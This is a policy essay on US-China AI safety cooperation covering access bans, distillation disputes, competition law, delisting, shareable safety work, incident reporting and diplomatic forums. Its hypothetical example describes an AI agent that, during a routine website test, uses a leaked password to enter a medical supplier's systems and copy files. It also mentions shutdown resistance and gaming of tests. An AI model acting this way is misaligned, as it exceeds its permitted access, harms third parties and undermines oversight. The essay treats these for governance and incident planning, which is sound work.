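In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies, including foreign subsidiaries, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve. OpenAI does not offer its services in China either, and in 2024 it began blocking access to its API from there.

These are commercial policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI could each make an exception for safety work. Without one, a Chinese developer can't easily compare its own models with the leading closed ones, although DeepSeek's policy depends on that comparison. Chinese evaluators seem to test these models anyway, since Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers models from both companies. But official access for named testers would be more reliable, and either company could withdraw it if someone misused it.

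The policies also affect trust, because a Chinese laboratory may wonder why it should let a company test its unreleased model when that company won't sell it a subscription. Anthropic could reply that selling to a rival carries a different risk from testing the rival's model, because the rival might use a subscription to copy Claude.

### Accusations of copying

Companies often use distillation on their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about secretly collecting a rival's outputs to do this. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused several Chinese start-ups of doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

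Those figures come from the accuser, which can see the accounts but has to infer who controlled them and why. They also don't measure how much the copying helped. A few million well-chosen answers might greatly improve a model's programming, or they might add little to what it could already do.

American officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Such an estimate depends heavily on how many people would have paid for the American model without the cheaper copy, and many users of a free Chinese model probably would not have.

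The accusations give American developers a practical reason to withhold detailed test records, which contain the outputs a copier wants, though they do not make it illegal to discuss safety with the accused firms. They also turn people who might otherwise support cooperation against it. A safety researcher at Anthropic who wants to share a test with Moonshot has to persuade colleagues whose job is to close accounts allegedly linked to Moonshot.

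### Competition law

Competition law is the only barrier here that isn't specific to China. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union and China have similar laws. Officials worry most about rivals agreeing to set prices, divide up customers or sell less.

Most safety cooperation is quite different from that. If Alibaba and OpenAI reported serious incidents to each other, or used the same test for biological risks, customers would lose little and could benefit. The companies would need to avoid discussing prices, customer lists and launch dates. American developers already work within these limits in the Frontier Model Forum.

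An agreement to delay new models is much riskier. The companies would be jointly holding back a product that customers want, and good intentions might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

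Firms could reduce the antitrust risk of agreeing to limit development by asking the US Justice Department for its view beforehand, though its answer would not bind courts in Brussels or Beijing. A government could also impose the limit by law, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. Competition law is therefore another reason to leave such limits to governments, besides the fact that no Chinese firm can promise them without Beijing's approval.

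### What the Chinese side wants

The people Graylin met in Shanghai in July asked most often for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions, export and risk lists, and complained less about tariffs than before. They saw delisting as an easy and visible sign of good faith, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for it. Huawei was the exception, because it had privately accepted that its listing was permanent.

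Their other requests included access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which they considered more achievable than access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. They were also willing to invest alongside Americans in the United States and in poorer countries. Beijing signalled that it could press Chinese exporters to compete less aggressively abroad. None of these requests or offers was about AI safety, which suggests that a shared interest in safety would not be enough to secure a deal.

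The same people doubted, with some reason, that the United States would honour an agreement. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only about four months, and Washington's policy on selling chips to China has changed several times since. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new military list and took it down within minutes. Chinese policy can be just as hard to predict. Beijing, for example, made Meta unwind its purchase of Manus. When each side doubts the other, small exchanges that each can check and stop are better than promises that bring benefits only years later.

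### Does a shortage of chips lead to less safety testing?

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe. They argued that a laboratory short of compute is more likely to cut corners, so a government that cared about safety would let China have more chips. Chinese developers would benefit from having more chips, but the argument could still be right.

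Testing takes up a larger share of a poorer laboratory's resources. By the compute estimate reported in Huxiu, tests that used 0.1% of OpenAI's compute for a month would use at least 3.6% of DeepSeek's. The real difference may be smaller, because smaller models take less compute to test. But Chinese engineers also spend time adapting models to domestic chips, and some of them could otherwise have worked on safety.

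However, the records of individual firms show that having more compute is not enough to make a firm do more on safety. The same estimate gives ByteDance's model-building team about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek has published a safety framework and ByteDance is not known to have one. Elon Musk's xAI has many chips but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. These are only a few firms, and they differ in many ways besides compute.

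Some of the safety information that most Chinese releases lack would take hardly any compute to provide. Writing down a safety threshold, naming a responsible person or publishing the results of a test already done takes staff time and a willingness to be criticised. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why this information is missing from model cards, though it might explain why a laboratory runs fewer long tests of AI agents, which can be expensive.

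It is also unclear whether extra chips would go to testing. A laboratory that is behind its rivals will be tempted to use them for a larger training run. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, more chips for China could also make the race closer and lead American developers to take less care.

The claim is therefore partly right about cost but mostly unproven as an argument for lifting chip controls. Washington could address it while keeping the controls by offering Chinese developers computing time on foreign servers for agreed safety tests only. An independent host could run the tests and prevent developers from using the time for training. Testing would improve if developers accepted the offer, while a refusal would suggest that something other than the shortage had been holding them back.

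### A trial delisting

In the Asia Society's field notes, Graylin proposes a conditional pilot in which Washington would take a few non-sensitive firms off a list and see whether they kept their commitments. He also proposes a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He judges the deal by whether it would improve on the present situation and give each side something new to verify, not by whether Beijing would have to give anything up.

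The notes don't specify terms, but in a trial with Alibaba, the Pentagon might suspend the listing for 12 months. In return, Alibaba would publish a safety framework within three months, let an agreed outside evaluator test its next flagship model before release, and report serious incidents within a few days. If Alibaba missed a deadline or blocked the tests, the listing would return automatically.

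Sceptics object that delisting gives firms real capability in exchange for goodwill, but how far this is true depends on the list. Taking Alibaba off the Pentagon's list would not entitle it to advanced chips, because export controls apply separately to any company based in China. Alibaba would gain a better reputation, easier relations with American partners and perhaps cheaper capital. An analyst quoted by Morningstar thinks the listing may deter American institutional investors, but also calls Alibaba's American business negligible.

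Taking Z.ai off the Entity List would be a bigger concession. The company could buy ordinary American software and equipment without a licence, though it still could not buy the best chips. Washington could restore the listing later but could not recover what Z.ai had bought or learned in the meantime, so a cautious government would start with the Pentagon's list.

Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He is more worried that the United States has nobody with the standing to run such an arrangement and no political coalition to sustain it. The Pentagon's February list supports his concern. According to O'Keeffe, officials withdrew it because it dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers. White House staff feared this would suggest the firms were no longer a threat, and the Pentagon restored both in June. A public deal with Alibaba would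 cause more trouble than that quiet omission did.

Offering to delist Alibaba in return for safety tests would also create a legal difficulty. The Pentagon is supposed to list companies because they meet the definition in the law, and Alibaba's lawyers could use the offer to argue to the judge that the listing had always been a bargaining chip. The government could avoid this by settling the lawsuit and having Alibaba make its safety promises in a separate agreement.

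The offer may soon lose its value. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they no longer operated in the United States, and WuXi has since won its removal in court. None of these removals required a concession on AI. If Alibaba wins its own case, it will get what Chinese firms most wanted without making any safety promise to Washington.

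## What could rival firms share without strengthening each other?

Delisting is a concession by one side. Other forms of cooperation could benefit both sides directly, as long as neither gives away more than it gains. That is hard to arrange in AI because knowledge about safety often has other uses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it a better product. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, but also improves its answers. A joint study of how AI might attack computer networks could require each country to describe the weak points in its own networks.

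Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

### Which areas are safest?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work for four risks. A joint project could make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

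| Area | What makes sharing safer | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system | The parties can limit checks to facts that both already know | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware; a partner may put a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols: written good practice | They record knowledge that both sides already have | A country or firm may bend a standard to suit itself |
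| Infrastructure: shared software and computing | All partners can use it, so a secret advantage is less likely | The same tools and chips can help build more capable or harmful models |
| Evaluations: testing abilities and safety | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Tests may reveal ways to draw out dangerous abilities, or need privileged access to models |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas to cooperate in than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not advise against the other two. The ranking is a judgement based on examples, and the risks vary a lot within each area. For example, rivals could safely share a test for biased answers, but inspecting a data centre could expose its security systems. The analysis also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so the safest project may achieve little.

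The largest later statement, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), mostly supports the conclusions of Bucknall and colleagues. It draws on more than 100 contributors, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, G42, OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as "areas of mutual interest", and adds risk thresholds and shared incident reporting. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues are therefore more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues, though they too exclude sensitive intellectual property. This support is only partly independent, because Bucknall contributed to the consensus and Mindermann helped write both papers.

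### What a warning gives away

Even a report with no technical details can help a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a verified warning. The warning helps others defend themselves. But advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

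In the model, a rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is likely enough to be advanced. Take a case with assumed numbers, in which 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced and a rival gains from speeding up if that chance is above 50%. A faster rival costs an advanced laboratory 4 units and a less advanced one 1 unit. The cost of preparing a report varies evenly between 0 and 20. Ding's formulas then give these results for two values of the benefit from reporting:

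| Benefit from reporting | Advanced laboratories that report | Less advanced laboratories that report | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 24% | 36% | 80% |

A larger reward for issuing warnings produces more of them, but each is more likely to speed up the race. If a laboratory warns only to reduce a shared danger, its warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident. If a government subsidizes reporting, the warnings may no longer lower that risk. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can make the rival less likely to react to each public warning.

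The model has only one sender and one rival, and there is little evidence yet that firms behave this way. Ding notes that it is impossible to determine from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's release plans. Still, the model suggests a qualification to Bucknall and colleagues' ranking of incident standards among the safer protocols. Rivals can safely agree on a reporting form, but they may learn something about the sender's progress from a completed one.

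### Four things to exchange

| Activity | What the parties exchange | What stays secret | Who could cheat, and how | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions and severity levels | Unpublished incidents | A government or firm defines its own failures out of scope | The parties classify the same past cases differently |
| Incident reports | What happened, the harm and the fix | Model weights, customer data and unfixed weaknesses | A firm stays silent or plays down the harm | Victims' records contradict the report |
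| Mutually recognised tests | Methods, conditions and results | Test questions and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | A developer trains for the test; a tester favours a local firm | Scores fall when a partner repeats the test with new questions |
| Checks on promises | The promise and evidence that the firm kept it | Weights, code and most training details | A firm tests one model and releases another, or hides a training run | The released model does not match the tested one; chip records do not add up |

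Agreeing on a shared vocabulary carries the least risk, but the parties would still have to settle disagreements. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows that one incident database counts cases where AI caused or very nearly caused harm, while another also includes events that could cause it. A blocked break-in might count in both, but a law that requires actual damage would leave it out. American and Chinese experts could separately classify the same ten past cases and then compare answers, which would expose disagreements that a glossary might hide.

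**Incident reports** are riskier because a firm has to admit a failure, possibly to a competitor. Casper and colleagues compare them with the accident data that rival aircraft makers pool. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI agent's failure is often easier to hide than a plane crash.

For **mutually recognised tests**, the World Internet Conference's 2026 report suggests starting by exchanging methods and running joint tests, and only gradually exploring recognition of results. It also recommends that testers distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, a distinction that matters most for open-weight models.

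*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes ways to protect sensitive results: redacting them, sending the riskiest only to testers with strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement is probably the weakest of these between an American laboratory and a Chinese one, because its value depends on enforcement abroad. If results are redacted, a partner who cannot see the transcripts may miss a badly run test.

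Mutual recognition of test results could start with findings that a model is dangerous. If a Chinese tester found a Chinese model dangerous, an American agency could reasonably accept the finding without repeating the work, because the tester would have little reason to invent it. The agency could still check findings that a model is safe, so neither country would have to trust the other's safety certificates at the start.

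**Checking promises** can be simple when a firm has promised to publish something, as DeepSeek has promised to publish model cards. The World Internet Conference sets out three levels of checking: reading a firm's records, testing how its model behaves, and technical checks such as confirmation from the hardware. A middle option is for the tester to publish a hash of the weights it examined. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight release can compute its hash and see whether it is the model that was tested. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model unless they have special access.

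Limits on training are the hardest promises to check. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and how capable their internal models are. Sharing this could help governments decide when to hold back, but it would reveal much more than Bucknall and colleagues consider easy to share. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a central research challenge is to show whether a party has complied while revealing as little as possible.

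Rivals can develop verification methods together, because both sides need to trust them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. The treaty they were trying to verify dated from 1974, so this kind of cooperation can take a long time. A crisis might speed it up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a threat that led rivals to cooperate relatively quickly.

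### An AI agent breaks out: a worked example

The following case is hypothetical, and its deadlines are assumptions. A Chinese cloud firm rents servers to a software company, which uses an AI agent to test its own website. At nine on a Monday morning, the cloud firm's security staff find that the agent has obtained a leaked password, used it to enter the systems of a medical supplier in Ohio, and copied some files. The staff stop the agent at 9.40 and find no sign that a person told it to break in.

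A firm might not have to report an incident yet under a rule that requires proven harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 for usually waiting until harm has occurred. Its framework uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three groups: "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard". A loss of developer control triggers escalation at once, even without confirmed harm.

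Reviewers could disagree about this case because the cloud firm stopped the agent within the hour. Gomez and colleagues applied their framework to ten incidents and rated one involving a misaligned autonomous agent as only an alert. The cloud firm would do better with a simple rule to report whenever an agent enters a foreign system without permission, whatever the damage. If a firewall blocked the agent, the firm could report a near miss on a slower timetable.

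**What goes in the report?** The components below follow a template described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, with the firm's response added.

| Field | The firm's first notice | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | An agent entered an outside system without permission | Nothing |
| Harm and severity | Files copied; severity unknown | The contents of the files |
| Technical data | Model version, times, internet addresses and use of a leaked password | Weights, customer code and the password |
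| Who is affected | One medical supplier in the United States | The supplier's name, except from the supplier and the authorities |
| Context | A routine website test; no human instruction found so far | The customer's business plans |
| Response | Agent stopped at 9.40; records saved | Details of the firm's own defences |

The firm tells the supplier first, within an hour, so that the supplier can change its password. Within six hours, the firm notifies the Chinese authorities, who pass a short notice to their American counterparts through the official US-China incident channel. The firm also tells the model's developer. Other laboratories get an anonymous summary once the supplier is safe, so competitors learn less.

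Chinese law could slow this down. Rules from 2021 forbid giving details of unpublished software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A leaked password is probably not covered. But if the agent had found a new flaw in an American program, the firm could tell the program's maker but not OpenAI. The governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what a first notice may contain.

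The six-hour limit is modelled on India's existing reporting rule, which covers some AI-assisted attacks. There is no common standard to adopt. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 rules on reporting serious incidents and found that their time limits were not comparable. Outside the EU and its member states, no rule linked a defined level of severity to a deadline. In this example, the six hours run from the first credible sign of a break-in, so the firm cannot gain time by delaying its investigation. A fuller report follows after three days and a final one after 30.

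The American authorities then compare the notice with the supplier's records. The notice gives them another explanation for what may have looked like a Chinese attack, but they do not have to believe it. They can ask the cloud firm to let an agreed examiner inspect its saved records. Meanwhile, the firm checks whether other agents on its servers have done the same thing, and the developer tries to reproduce the behaviour. The final report gives the cause and the fix, and evaluators can turn the case into a new test.

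The firm could lie about how many files the agent copied, but the supplier's records might show the real number. It would be more serious if the firm described a deliberate attack as an accident. The choice of target and the later use of the files could raise suspicion, but neither would prove the attack was deliberate. Honest firms also need a reason to report. India's guidelines recommend a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. That protection should cover prompt and accurate reports, but not firms that hide a break-in.

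### Does the Incidents at Sea comparison hold?

At the Shanghai conference in July, speakers in a session on cooperation argued that countries could connect their AI rules without identical laws. Graylin and colleagues report that the speakers cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. Before the agreement, American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been passing dangerously close, and some ships had collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

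According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required both navies to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping areas. Surveillance ships had to keep a safe distance from what they were watching. The navies could still spy on each other, and neither had to reduce its fleet.

Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says that the talks took only two nine-day sessions because naval staff handled them as a practical matter, away from political attention. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents. Both had sailors at risk, so each benefited from the rules even if it distrusted the other. These are good reasons to expect such an agreement to last.

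The navies were under government command, but most advanced AI belongs to private firms and their customers. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe private-sector involvement as missing from this year's official plans. A captain could usually see which ship had come too close, but an AI agent may be hard to trace because it can work through rented servers in a third country using someone else's password. The victim of an AI break-in may also never notice it, whereas a near-collision had witnesses on both sides.

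Identity credentials could partly serve the purpose for AI agents that flags serve for ships. Casper and colleagues report that developers are converging on such credentials, though compliance is uneven. Because an attacker would omit or steal them, they would help most with accidents, which the 1972 agreement also handled best.

The United States and China have their own, less successful maritime precedent, a 1998 agreement that set up consultations on military safety at sea. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) judged it inadequate after a confrontation over an American surveillance ship. The South China Morning Post reports that the talks were suspended in 2022 but that the two militaries later met again. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still see the talks as a useful model because they show that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow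 talks that benefit both.

Both assessments are fair. The 1998 talks survived for decades, but consultations alone did not give captains rules to follow. For AI, the more useful part of the 1972 agreement is its rules of conduct. Cloud firms could agree to stop an agent that has broken out, preserve its records, tell the victim and make no use of anything it copied. They could follow those rules even when their governments were not speaking.

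### Misuse or loss of control?

Graylin expected proposals on cyber, biological and chemical misuse to win more Chinese support than those on loss of control. One reason is that governments can oppose criminals and terrorists together without admitting that their own firms' models may be hard to control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also recommends narrow talks on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, in which experts would exchange good practice without negotiating an arms-control treaty.

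The World Internet Conference's 2026 report gives some support to this view. It counts misuse among the most pressing risks and suggests starting cooperation with subjects such as AI agents, cyber misuse, fraud and biosecurity. It says catastrophic risks, including loss of control, are less well understood and need early assessment.

But the same report, to which staff of leading Chinese firms contributed, calls for international research on extreme scenarios, including loss of control over superintelligent AI. This interest isn't new. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements with Chinese participants, including one from 2024 that names loss of control as a possible threat to humanity's survival. In the Shanghai field notes, Kristy Loke sees an overlap between Western concerns about control and Xi Jinping's account of risks "internal"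 to AI systems. China's official safety framework of September 2026 is stronger evidence of Chinese interest in these risks.

Rivals may agree most easily to work on the risks that are hardest to share research on safely. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and cyber tests can reveal weaknesses in real networks. A method for detecting whether a model resists shutdown in a simulated office could be easier to exchange, by the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues. Governments might start with general talks on biological misuse, while AI laboratories work together in more detail on shutdown tests.

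The parties may not need to agree on how to classify incidents. The cloud firm's report could state that an agent entered an outside system without permission. Chinese officials could treat that as a cybersecurity matter and American researchers could treat it as a loss of control, and the supplier in Ohio would get the same warning.

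## Which forum could bring American, Chinese and Gulf firms together?

A Chinese cloud firm that wants to warn an American laboratory about a runaway AI agent needs somewhere to send the warning. No existing forum is an obvious choice. The US-China dialogue does not include companies, and the company pledges of autumn 2026 came mostly from Western firms. The United Nations' dialogue on AI is open to every country but cannot compel anyone to act.

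| Forum | Who belongs | Do firms take part? | What is binding? | Are the US, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | No formal role | No published duties beyond the agreement to create an incident channel | No, only the US and China |
| WAICO | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Not as signatories | The founding agreement, for member governments only | No. China belongs and the US does not; Emirati and Saudi membership is unconfirmed |
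| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | They can join discussions | Nothing | All four may attend |
| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies | Yes | Nothing; the promises are voluntary | No. Neither the US nor China signed; Gulf participation is unconfirmed |
| White House accord | US government and six American companies | Yes | Nothing in law, but there are deadlines | No, only the US |
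| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists and policy experts | Not as companies | Nothing | American and Chinese experts attend; Gulf participation is unconfirmed |

### Two Western pledges

The White House accord has the firmest timetable. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

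No Chinese or Gulf firm is among the six. But the Abu Dhabi fund MGX owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and presumably in SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, so it has a financial interest in the results of the audits. The White House could hardly invite Alibaba while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. G42 would be easier to admit, especially if it becomes an American company by next April, as envisaged in the July export rule. Chinese firms could still use the accord without joining it. If the January standards are public, DeepSeek could hire an auditor to check its controls against them.

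The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is more international. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase leaves firms as much discretion as "as appropriate" did in the Seoul commitments. The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google and Meta did not sign.

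It is unconfirmed whether any of the other seven companies is Chinese or from the Gulf. Beijing's absence would not necessarily stop a Chinese firm from signing, since three Chinese firms signed the Seoul commitments individually. MiniMax or Z.ai would give up little by signing the Paris Call, and the shared alerts could be useful to both. But sending Z.ai an alert that contained unpublished technical details might require an American export licence.

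### WAICO and the United Nations

WAICO's membership is almost the reverse of the Paris Call's. Its 29 founders include no major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Beijing has pitched the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. A safety rule agreed there would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which build the most capable models.

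Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is confirmed as a member of WAICO. Joining would have been awkward for the UAE, because the United States gave it the export status of a close ally in the same month that WAICO's founders signed. It would also have helped everyone else, since a Gulf member could tell American partners what WAICO was planning. Firms on either side should check the official signatory list before they treat a Gulf government as a go-between.

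The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue is the only forum in the table where companies can speak alongside governments and all four countries may attend. But it covers only non-military AI, and its meetings produce a summary rather than rules.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about how much the UN should do. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Six days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges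 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing can therefore pursue both routes, while the Trump administration is comfortable only with bilateral talks.

### What scientists can agree on

Western and Chinese scientists have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, who helps lead CnAISDA. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

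The participants speak for themselves, so no laboratory has to follow what they sign. But they can discuss loss of control when officials find the subject too sensitive or too speculative. Similar contacts continue elsewhere, such as at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July, where the speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan of CnAISDA and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. A company that wants to try out an idea before involving its lawyers could start at a meeting like this.

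### The US-China talks, May to September

The US-China dialogue includes the two governments whose firms build the strongest models. The two countries launched it in May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing. Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. Officials did not hold the first session until four months after the launch.

That session took place in New York in the week before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing most wanted to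 reopen, were not up for discussion. Li called the talks "not bad", and China did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

Bessent told CNBC he also wanted protocols for the main risks, such as AI agents that run out of control and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Chinese and American experts already overlap on similar subjects.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. This puts trade officials in the talks. The ministry runs China's export controls, so it could help to clear a model for foreign testing. But trade negotiators don't know how to investigate a misbehaving agent, and a quarrel over tariffs could hold up the AI talks.

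On 24 September, the day the commerce ministry spoke, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. He said China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent had already proposed the alert system, so Roytburg concluded that the administration's public stance and private diplomacy did not fully match.

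The two governments announced the results of the summit on 25 and 26 September. They had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The Americans promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used only "AI".

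The difference in names is probably harmless. A bigger problem is that neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was also unclear what each would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That line needed no list of qualifying events because leaders decided for themselves when a crisis was bad enough to use it, but an official who receives a report about a stolen password needs a rule for deciding whether it counts as an incident.

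### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected participants in the Shenzhen dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts. Sharing methods for testing models before release would have been a significant advance on a hotline.

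Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The July rule had freed G42 from the licence conditions that limited such rentals, and the new step may restore some of those limits. It also shows that Washington and Beijing can change what Gulf hosts may do without any Gulf government taking part.

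By 17 November the two governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

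Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit he also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

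The leaders clearly discussed AI in November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. There is no public confirmation of a separate session where officials compared testing methods. One may have taken place quietly, but nobody outside government can rely on its results. The two leaders also agreed to an incident channel, but there is no public sign yet that anyone has used it.

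The one new claim from Shenzhen was Bessent's statement on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation", a much narrower promise. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xiong's report, from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement.

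### Companies have a duty but no seat

The only hint of a role for companies came before the September talks. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government's summit text includes that request. JPMorgan lent its headquarters for the September meeting but did not take part.

Bessent does expect companies to take responsibility. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management rather than its agents, and said that laboratories could slow development at any time. It would make sense to give the firms a way to report such incidents too, since a government usually learns of them from the company involved.

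The Gulf's absence could matter just as much. Suppose an American laboratory runs an agent on G42's servers in Abu Dhabi, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu. Under the September agreement, Washington would presumably warn Beijing. But G42 might hold the best records of what the agent did, and the UAE has no part in the channel. Beijing would have to request those records through Washington, which would ask the laboratory to get them from G42. A standing rule that hosts keep their records and name a contact would save hours without requiring full Emirati membership of the dialogue.

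### What companies told the Security Council

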